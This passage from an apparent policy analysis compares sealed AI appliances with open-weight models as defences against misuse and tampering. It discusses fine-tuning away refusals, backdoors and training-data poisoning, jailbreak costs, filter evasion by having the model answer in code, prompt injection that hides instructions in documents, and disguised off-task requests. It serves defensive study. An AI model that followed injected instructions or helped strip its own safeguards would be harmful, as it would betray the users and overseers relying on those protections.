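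Sakurai proposes checking who guards a server. That organisation signs a certificate for the processor's unique ID, and the verifier rejects any machine without one. The check adds only about 5 milliseconds to attestation. Intel has developed a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for cloud providers. These schemes suit a bank that rents cloud servers and wants to know that they are in the provider's data centre. They do much less for sealed appliances, where the customer guards the server. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the certified machines.

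CloakLM instead scatters the weights around GPU memory so that a thief who copies the memory gets a jumble. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and report almost no loss of speed. They estimate that confidential computing increases delay by roughly 10–20%, well above the 2% in Nvidia's best benchmark result. But their method does not protect against someone who controls the host's operating system, because that person can find out where each piece went.

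Amulet offers stronger protection but adds much more overhead. A small enclave disguises the model's weights by multiplying them by secret random matrices, turning a weight matrix X into P × X × Q. The disguised model can then run on an unprotected GPU, while the enclave disguises each input to match and converts the result back into a usable answer. Mao and colleagues, who built the system, prove that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals.

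A model protected by Amulet takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as an unprotected one. That is still eight or nine times faster than running the whole model inside a small enclave of the kind found in personal devices. The largest model tested was GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. Amulet's protection also depends on the enclave's memory staying secret. An owner who could read that memory, as the 2025 attacks allowed on servers, could recover P and Q and undo the disguise.

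## What tampering does sealing prevent, and can misusers get the same thing from open models?

While its seal holds, a sealed appliance stops the customer from removing the model's refusals, training it to do something new, or giving a changed copy to others. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do all three. But people who only want a model that will help them cause harm don't need to break into an appliance if they can download an open model that is nearly as good. On most measures in 2026, the best open models were three to seven months behind the best closed ones. The seal's effect on total misuse therefore depends on what the sealed model can do that open models can't.

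### What the holder of open weights can change

| Change | Open weights | Intact sealed appliance | Hosted API with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off filters outside the model | Yes | No, if the filters run inside the protected virtual machine | No |
| Remove refusals by fine-tuning | Yes | No | Possible if the provider's checks miss it |
| Add harmful abilities | Yes | No | Possible if the provider's checks miss it |
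| Pass the altered copy on | Yes | No | No, because the weights stay on the provider's servers |

Filters outside the model are the easiest safeguard to remove. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish filters to accompany their open models, but anyone who runs a model can trivially disable them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

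Refusals take more work to remove because they are part of the weights, but removing them still costs little. Sokhansanj (2025) reports in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that one team, using 2024 technology, stripped most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make them harder to remove.

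Fine-tuning can also add abilities the developer never intended. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes altered open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Most people who use an altered model don't need to know how to alter one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one person's modification can give many users an unsafe model. The developer can't recall the original model, and licence terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

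Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers can study an open model, with no provider monitoring them, to find weaknesses in similar closed models. A sealed product built on a public model, such as Locai One, would be especially exposed to this.

### Altered models in circulation

On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, researchers have found thousands of models that people have altered to no longer refuse requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026, counts 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies.

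10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend these models. It used an AI model to classify the applications, which labelled 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the other 75% as usable for either legitimate or harmful purposes. These figures are approximate because nobody checked the classifications against human judgement.

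Other counts differ because researchers searched in different ways. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold one or more models), but he used broad search terms such as "roleplay", so his total may include some models with their safeguards intact. 10a Labs discarded about 30% of its search results as irrelevant.

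The growth in altered models is clearer than their total number. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, compared with about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original altered models a month until late 2025, when somebody released a tool that automates the work. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

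Sokhansanj gave unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion. However, compliance rates don't measure the quality of the help, and a small model may give a would-be criminal poor advice.

Many of the altered models are small. 10a Labs found that 41% of its entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models are harder to misuse because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. This is plausible, but Z.AI, which co-developed the framework, has an interest in the argument because it publishes some of the largest open models.

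Altered models are easier to use if someone else supplies the hardware. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to them through its own API, so its customers need neither powerful computers nor technical skill. Such services seem to have been rare until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one altered model among the 529 on a major API marketplace.

These studies show that misusers can easily find models that don't refuse requests, and that the supply of such models is growing. None of the studies measures how much harm people did with them.

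### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Customers can change some closed models. If a hosted API offers fine-tuning, they can upload training examples to change how the model behaves, without ever holding the weights.

Fine-tuning and other changes can weaken a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite a series of studies in which such changes brought out harmful behaviour in models that had seemed relatively safe, and note that several of the studies used fine-tuning APIs. In one of the cited studies, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that this can also happen by accident.

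A provider has several chances to catch this. It can check who the customer is and screen the training examples before using them. It can then test whether the new model still refuses dangerous requests, and filter prompts and answers while the customer uses it. If the provider finds a problem, it can delete the altered model, whereas nobody can delete every copy of an altered open model.

Screening the examples is the weakest of these checks. Casper and colleagues describe reliable detection as an unsolved problem when customers deliberately disguise harmful training data. Screening also can't catch accidental damage, because the data that causes it contains no harmful content. Testing the finished model should catch more, but only for the kinds of request the provider thinks to include.

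A supplier of sealed appliances would find these checks harder to run. If an air-gapped appliance let its owner fine-tune the model, the supplier would not see the training data or the result. Google's connected appliance avoids the problem by offering no way to retrain the model, which is safer but less useful to a customer with specialised needs.

### Models built to resist tampering

Some researchers are trying to make sealing less necessary by building models that stay safe even when anyone can download and alter them. They either leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the finished model to resist later changes.

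Leaving harmful material out of the training data has so far worked better than adding defences after training. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats before training, and their models ended up with much less knowledge of the subject. Fine-tuning can easily remove a refusal, but an attacker has to teach the model any knowledge it never had. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later.

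The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. The resulting models withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. This is a good result by the field's standards, but Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, write in their review that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A shortage of suitable training data might slow an attacker more than the cost, but they say this is also unclear.

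Filtering has other limits:

- **The model can look things up.** When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a text that contained the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper, it could still answer questions about biological threats. Many AI systems can now search the web. A model with no background in biology may search less skilfully than an expert one, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.
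- **It depends on how the developer does it.** Wallace and colleagues (2025) found that one form of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.
- **It suits only some kinds of harm.** It works best for whole fields of science or engineering. It works less well for simple tendencies such as offensive language, and for narrow scientific topics. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so whether filtering can help there remains an open question.

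Training a finished model to resist changes has a worse record. Some of these methods try to make a model "unlearn" what it knows about a dangerous subject. Developers of these methods often report that their models withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* notes that attackers can reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. Methods that resist tampering longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

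More recent assessments largely agree. In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) called data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after a model's release, and still listed reliable unlearning as a goal for future research.

Few developers report using these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different developer. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported testing the effects of deliberately fine-tuning its model for harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI said the altered versions of gpt-oss did not reach its threshold for "high" capability. Some developers may do more than they disclose.

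Data filtering could also make sealed appliances safer. A thief who extracts a model's weights can easily remove its refusals, but would still have to teach it any dangerous knowledge that the developer left out. A supplier worried about the attacks of 2025 could combine a seal with a filtered model. However, honest customers would also lose that knowledge, and a vaccine developer, for instance, might find the filtered model useless.

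### Tampering before delivery

Somebody could also alter a model before the customer receives it. Sealing protects fairly well against tampering in transit, because signatures, authenticated encryption and remote attestation expose changes to the software or weights.

Open models are often modified by more people before they reach users. One person fine-tunes the developer's model, another merges it with a different one, and somebody else compresses the result for home computers. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains give a single bad actor more chances to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. For example, a coding model might write secure programs except when a certain company's name appears in the prompt, and then write insecure ones.

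A signature can't reveal tampering that happened before the supplier signed the model. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant an unwanted behaviour, regardless of the model's size. A supplier that had unknowingly trained on such documents would sign the model, and every appliance would accept it. The customer could test the model's answers but couldn't examine its weights for signs of a backdoor.

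Customers of open models can check more for themselves. If the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model file, customers can check that their download matches it. They can also study the weights, run their own tests, and read what other researchers have found. However, a compressed copy has a different fingerprint from the original, so customers who use somebody else's compressed copy can't use the fingerprint check, the simplest of these. They can avoid this by compressing the developer's original themselves.

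Researchers are developing ways to trace a model's origins, with mixed results. Statistical tests can show whether two models come from separate training runs, which could expose a seller who has relabelled someone else's model. Casper and colleagues consider the compute needed to test one pair of models small, but mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons. Watermarks, identifying marks hidden in a model or its output, can become undetectable after ordinary compression or fine-tuning. Cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model still require far too much compute for large models.

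Customers may also distrust the developer. An American bank might worry that the developer of a Chinese open-weight model had planted a backdoor.

A matching fingerprint doesn't rule out a backdoor planted by the developer, because it shows only that the file is the one the developer published. Sealing doesn't rule one out either. An appliance maker could put a Chinese open model inside a sealed box, and a buyer who couldn't inspect it would have to take the maker's word for which model it was. Open weights have an advantage here because outsiders can look for a backdoor, though they may not find one.

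### Can a misuser simply download another model?

People who assess open models often ask about marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as how much a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Sealing can be assessed similarly, by how much it reduces risk when other models remain available. Suppose a seal stops 100 people from misusing an appliance's model, but 90 of them could get equally good help from an open model. If those 90 switch to the open model, the seal prevents misuse by only ten people. Those ten might need the latest abilities, or they might be people who would misuse a machine at work but wouldn't look for another.

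The gap between open and closed models therefore matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures it with an index that combines many tests of ability. Two government bodies have run their own evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) give other estimates.

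| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July | The open model GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, about 4 in hacking |
| Mozilla | September | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
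| Raschka | December | Time taken to match earlier leading scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

CAISI got its figures by comparing release dates. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as a closed model from December 2025 and about as well at hacking as one from February 2026.

AISI found that the gap in hacking ability, which was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. Barry's later estimate of 6 to 7 months suggests that it may not have kept narrowing, although the two used different tests. The Decoder reports that CAISI's tracking since early 2025 shows Chinese models improving at hacking but consistently trailing American models.

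A few months can mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An older model may be good enough for most fraud, but an attacker looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software has more to gain from the newest one.

How much misuse a seal prevents depends partly on how the sealed model compares with open ones, and appliances don't always contain the newest models. In June 2026, the documentation for Google's connected appliance listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores about 140 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open model available to download since April, scores about 152. A customer who broke the appliance's seal to get an unrestricted model would have got a weaker one than they could have downloaded for free. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google later offered on air-gapped servers, scores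 about 156, so breaking that seal would have gained a customer more when the model was new.

A misuser may not need to alter an open model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with potentially harmful uses. CAISI (2026) judged the model's safeguards mixed overall, but found that they allowed it to help develop ways to exploit software flaws.

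### What the small gap implies

Supporters of open models welcome the small gap. Mozilla, which campaigns for an open internet, argues that open models have caught up on capability and price, so customers can own a model instead of renting one. Supporters can also argue that if an equally capable open model will appear within months, sealing a product only delays misuse, while honest customers can't inspect or adapt its model for as long as they own the machine.

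Critics of unrestricted release see the small gap between open and closed models as a reason for developers to be more careful about what they publish, rather than a reason to stop sealing. Casper and colleagues note that leading developers of closed models say their models are approaching critical levels of risk, so open models could soon reach those levels too. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence that open models are safe.

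Bengio and colleagues also warn that small marginal risks can add up. If five successive releases each raise a risk by 5%, each may look acceptable compared with the last, but together they raise the risk by about 28%. A supplier makes a similar mistake if it leaves its product unsealed because open models are nearly as good, and its model then becomes the baseline for the next supplier's decision.

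The delay may be valuable because software companies with access to a strong closed model could use it to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers have an equally capable open model. Six months is probably enough to fix a widely used web browser, which updates itself, but not the control systems of a water company that replaces its equipment every 20 years.

The marginal-risk argument doesn't apply when the harm depends on altering one particular system. Downloading a different model doesn't help a fraudster who wants a bank's loan-assessment model to approve bad applications, or an intruder who wants a hospital's model to give its doctors wrong answers. A seal that keeps these people out is just as valuable even as open models improve.

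## What misuse can pass through a sealed system that nobody has altered?

Sealing an AI system does little to stop people who misuse it without altering it. A sealed model answers prompts just as a hosted one does, and someone who steals a doctor's password gets the same answers as the doctor. The seal helps indirectly by keeping the supplier's safeguards in place, so how much misuse it prevents depends on how good those safeguards are.

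People can misuse an unaltered system in four main ways. They can jailbreak the model, log in with someone else's credentials, or use a permitted function for a harmful purpose, such as getting a letter-writing tool to produce a fraudulent letter. They can also hide instructions in a document that the system will read, which is called prompt injection.

| Route | Does sealing help? | Does narrowness help? | Does monitoring help? |
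|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Only by keeping filters in place | Yes, if the model stays within its task | Yes, against repeated attempts |
| Harmful use of a permitted function | No | Only by limiting what the function can do | Yes, often more than anything else |
| Stolen or shared credentials | No, though an air gap can | Yes, it limits what the thief can do | Yes, unless staff share accounts |
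| Prompt injection | No | Yes, it limits what the instructions can trigger | Sometimes, if it acts quickly enough |

### How long closed models resist jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it. By late 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had found one in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

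Some models have become much harder to jailbreak. The institute's experts tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. They jailbroke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed more than seven hours for the second and had to invent a new technique.

The testers sometimes have access that ordinary users lack. When they examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave them safeguard prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some enforcement during the tests. A novice without this access would probably need much longer to get past the safeguards. But the owner of an air-gapped appliance, like the testers, could keep trying after many failed attempts, because no provider could close their account.

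Protection also varies with the kind of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. It also found that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it. The least protected closed models were jailbroken about as quickly as open-weight ones, so a sealed appliance containing such a model would offer little protection against jailbreaks.

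Experts were still jailbreaking models in 2026. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours (CNAS, 2026). It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute also jailbroke Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, within hours for single exchanges and within days for long, multi-step tasks.

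The research nonprofit FAR.AI has compared models by the cost of breaking them. It broke known jailbreaks down into their basic parts, built a tool that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

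| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's cost figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and it found that expertise increased the number of successful jailbreaks tenfold for some models. A skilled attacker might therefore succeed where FAR.AI's tool failed, and the institute's experts did jailbreak Claude Fable 5. The Gemini result is relevant to sealed systems because Google sells Gemini for use on customers' premises. But FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, not the Flash models listed for Google's appliances, and the filters may also differ.

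Newer models are better at resisting jailbreaks without outside filters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, tested without such filters, refused 98.2% of jailbreak prompts in the most severe biological category, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI's attack programs generated the prompts to beat earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra has probably learned more than how to recognise particular attacks.

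GPT-5.6 Sol refused about a tenth of OpenAI's hardest biological prompts but withstood everything in FAR.AI's test. The prompts differed, though the main reason for the gap is probably that OpenAI switched off the filters outside the model for its own test. If so, a sealed system that ran the same model without those filters would be much weaker against misuse.

### Filters on prompts and answers

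Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on such filters. Its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are separate models that check prompts and answers for harmful content. Anthropic writes rules about what is allowed, uses them to generate artificial examples, and trains the classifiers on those examples. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

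In Anthropic's automated tests of the first version of its classifiers, 86% of advanced jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers on. The second version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refuses fewer harmless requests and costs much less to run.

| | First version (2025) | Second version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test result | Success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
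| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in a public contest | None in 1,700 hours of testing |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two main test results in the table are not directly comparable because one test used a fixed set of attacks and the other let people invent their own.

The first version checked prompts and answers separately, which attackers exploited by having the model answer in code. If a prompt told the model to use one substance's name for another, the answer could look harmless to a filter that checked it without the prompt. Anthropic therefore built a classifier that checks the prompt and answer together. This more than halved the number of successful attacks but increased computing costs by 50%.

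To reduce computation, Anthropic added a first check called a probe. It checks the intermediate numbers a model produces while generating an answer for patterns associated with harmful content. The model has to calculate these numbers anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. Only exchanges that the probe flags go on to the classifiers, which need more computation. A false alarm therefore uses some computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

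These are good results, but Anthropic was testing its own product. It designed the filters mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence about fraud or blackmail. An attack also counted as successful only if it got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no attack did this, but an attacker who got useful answers to three of the questions would not have been counted as successful.

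Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Anthropic tested attacks on the first version, some techniques lowered the model's score on a difficult science exam from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered it less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find techniques that preserve more of the model's ability.

### Building the filters into a sealed appliance

A supplier can put filters like these inside the appliance's protected virtual machine, next to the model. The probe has to run there because it uses the model's intermediate numbers. The model then won't run if the customer removes the filters, whereas the user of an open-weight model can switch them off. The drop in extra computation from about 24% to 1% matters more for an appliance than for a data centre, because the customer can't easily add another graphics processor when the filters slow the machine down.

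A customer who can't remove a filter also can't correct its mistakes. Suppose a hospital's appliance writes 500 letters a day, and its filters wrongly block them as often as Anthropic's block ordinary requests. At the 0.38% rate of Anthropic's first version, the filters would block about two letters a day. At 0.05%, they would block one every four days. A real hospital's rate could be higher, because clinical notes mention toxins, infections and overdoses far more often than ordinary conversations do.

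Stricter filters can block more harmless requests. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that a safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Vetted researchers can apply for looser restrictions on OpenAI's hosted service. A supplier of air-gapped machines could also loosen restrictions for vetted customers, but it would have to deliver a different version of the software and trust each customer to keep it from people who might misuse it.

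Filters also get out of date, so a new jailbreak will work on a sealed machine until the supplier updates the filters.

### Permitted functions and harmful purposes

Some misuse needs no jailbreak because the request looks ordinary. A shop and a fraudster might send the same email asking a customer to confirm their delivery address. UK AISI observes that misuse with few harmless counterparts may be easier to defend against. Persuasive business emails have millions of harmless counterparts, far more than instructions for growing a dangerous virus.

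Bengio and colleagues say the misuse of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe it is. They also report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, malicious groups, some linked to states, are using AI tools to help with cyber operations. Many of these companies keep their strongest models on their own servers, which evidently does not prevent misuse by itself.

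A provider can find cases of misuse because requests pass through its servers. The supplier of an air-gapped appliance sees no requests, so it would have few cases to report even if customers misused its machines every day. The lack of published cases involving sealed appliances is therefore weak evidence that they are safer.

Users can also split a harmful project into steps that are each acceptable. Someone planning to break into a company might ask one day how its login software works, another day for a program that tests passwords, and later for a summary of its staff directory. OpenAI includes this risk in its planning for Astra and assesses misuse across whole campaigns, because users can spread the steps over several sessions, accounts and products.

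A filter that judges one exchange at a time will struggle to spot a harmful task split across several requests. Detecting it requires reviewing many requests together, which the customer can do on a sealed appliance if the appliance keeps logs. A system with a narrow function also gives a misuser fewer steps to combine. For example, a machine that only transcribes dictation can't test passwords, although a fraudster could still use it to type up a false invoice.

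### Stolen and shared logins

A model normally responds to whoever is logged in, even on a sealed machine. If a nurse leaves a terminal unlocked, or a former employee still has a working password, an intruder can do anything the account allows.

The risk from a stolen account grows with the account's privileges. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers hacking help that it withholds from other users, which makes their accounts attractive to criminals. It lists the takeover of trusted accounts among the threats it plans for, and it requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before using the programme.

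A stolen password to an appliance on an isolated network is useless without access to the building or its internal network, whereas a thief can use a stolen password to a hosted service from anywhere. This protection comes from the isolation, so an open-weight model on the same network would have it too. It also doesn't stop a colleague who borrows the password.

Shared accounts weaken monitoring. If twelve people on a ward use one login, the logs may show that someone asked for help with a forged prescription, but not who. Giving each person their own account costs little and would help on any of these systems.

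### Instructions hidden in documents

In prompt injection, the attacker may never touch the system. They put instructions into a web page, an email or a file and wait for somebody else's AI system to read it. Language models receive both their instructions and the material they read as text, and they sometimes follow commands in that material. For example, a supplier bidding for a contract might hide a sentence in its proposal telling any AI system reading it to recommend the bid.

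Attackers have often got round models' safeguards using inputs alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, cite a public contest that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks. The contest defined prompt injection broadly, as any input designed to get round a model's safeguards. Attack success rates reported by developers were falling by late 2025 but were still high.

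Results from 2026 are better. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, tried 1,810 selected attacks meant to make Astra steal or destroy data, break into systems or send money without permission. An attacker with 15 attempts at a given scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attacks, so about one in 480 succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who can send thousands of emails could still expect some successes.

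A sealed appliance is exposed to the same attacks, because its customer bought it to read documents and many of those documents come from outside. If an air gap keeps the machine off the internet, hidden instructions can't make the model send patient records to an online address, but they could still make it leave an allergy out of a summary.

Limiting what the application can do helps more, since an injected instruction can only use the functions that the application has. An attacker has many options if the tool can send email, delete files and make payments, but can only make the text wrong if the tool just displays text for a person to read.

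Monitoring can help if it works quickly. OpenAI runs a system alongside Astra that looks for actions outside the user's instructions and can pause the conversation when it finds them. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may miss some of these actions and that harm can occur before it steps in. A tool that needs a person's approval before it makes a payment is slower, but the check happens before the payment can do harm.

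### Does a general model stay within one task?

Suppliers usually narrow a general model with written instructions, hidden from users, about which questions to answer. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, including ones for a bank, a personnel department and medical appointments. For each assistant, they listed allowed and forbidden behaviour, gave examples of both, and told the model to resist attempts to change its role.

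They then gave each assistant questions that belonged to its task and exam questions that didn't. They also had another model rewrite the exam questions to look as if they belonged. The appointments assistant might get a maths problem presented as a scheduling question, for instance. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Answered questions within its task | Refused plain off-task questions | Refused disguised off-task questions |
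|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B), open weights | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B), open weights | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best closed models of 2025 mostly kept to their task, but smaller and cheaper ones often didn't. This matters for appliances because a supplier with limited hardware has good reason to choose a small model. Even leading OpenAI and Anthropic models answered a programming request outside their task after Lei and colleagues rewrote the question further.

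The off-task questions were harmless, so the study measures how well a model keeps to its role, not how often it helps with a crime. A user who got the appointments assistant to discuss chemistry would still have to get past its refusal training and any filters. The task limit adds to these barriers, but it is weak in some models.

Once a model had answered one disguised question, it was less likely to refuse others in the same conversation. Lei and colleagues first got each model to answer a disguised question while acting as the personnel assistant, then tested it again in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised questions and from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain ones. An application that starts a new conversation for every job should avoid much of this effect, so tools that process one document at a time should be less vulnerable to it than chatbots.

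Simple reminders sometimes helped. When Lei and colleagues added a line after each question telling the model to go back to its original instructions, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still answered 98.3% of proper ones. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse nearly half of the questions it was supposed to answer, so a supplier would need to test each model separately.

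Suppliers can also train a model to stay within its task. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Contractor, 2024) compared written instructions with several kinds of training in three families of models. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best if the training data included a wide variety of irrelevant requests, while a method called Circuit Breakers did well when the data was less varied. Sealing makes this training more useful because the customer can't fine-tune it away. However, the model still has its other abilities, and a user might reach them by disguising a request well enough.

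Neither study tested a fixed form, in which the user chooses from menus and never writes to the model directly. In principle, this is the strongest of these limits. If the user chooses one of ten letter types and one of five languages, there are only 50 possible requests, and the supplier can test them all before delivery. The protection weakens if the form includes a free-text box or the model reads a document that someone else wrote.

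### A discharge-letter tool and an open prompt box

Suppose a hospital can buy the same sealed model in two forms. One is a prompt box where staff can type anything. The other is a tool that reads a patient's clinical notes and drafts a discharge letter, the summary sent to the family doctor when the patient leaves hospital. The tool has a single button marked "Draft letter".

| Harmful request | Open prompt box | Discharge-letter tool |
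|---|---|---|
| Write malicious software | Possible if the safeguards fail | Possible only if the user hides the request in the notes, and both the task limits and the safeguards fail |
| Help make a biological weapon | Possible if the safeguards fail | The same as for malicious software |
| Write a scam email | Often possible, because it can look like ordinary business | Possible only if the task limits fail |
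| Summarise a patient's record for a blackmailer | Possible if the user can copy the record | Possible if the user can open the record |
| Write a false letter to obtain controlled drugs | Possible, but the user has to imitate the hospital's format | Easy, and the letter comes out in the hospital's format |
| Follow a hidden instruction to leave out an allergy | Possible if the user submits the document | Possible whenever the tool reads the document |

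The tool is much safer for the first three requests. A staff member could type a request for malicious software into the notes, but it would have to get past the instructions to write only letters as well as the safeguards that protect the prompt box. The hospital would also have a record of the attempt under that person's login.

The tool offers no such advantage for the other three, because they use the function it was built for. A filter can't distinguish a false letter about a patient in severe pain from a true one. The tool may make the fraud more convincing, since a pharmacist is more likely to trust a letter in the hospital's usual format. If the tool automatically reads every referral and scanned letter in a patient's file, hidden instructions could also reach it more often than they would reach the prompt box.

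The supplier can reduce these risks by checking the letter before anyone sees it. A simple program could compare the drugs, doses and allergies in the letter with the hospital's structured records and flag any difference. It could also reject anything that doesn't fit the template, such as code. These checks are practical for a discharge letter because its contents are predictable. They would be nearly impossible for an open prompt box, where code may be what the user needs.

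Sealing the tool protects these checks only if the supplier puts both the checks and the application inside the protected virtual machine. If the hospital's own programs can send prompts straight to the model, a technician can bypass the button and give the model any prompt without breaking the seal.

The checks would also miss a false letter if the same person had falsified the records it came from. The hospital would have a better chance of catching that by comparing letters with test results and pharmacy orders, which other people enter.

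## Who can watch for misuse and repair faults after delivery?

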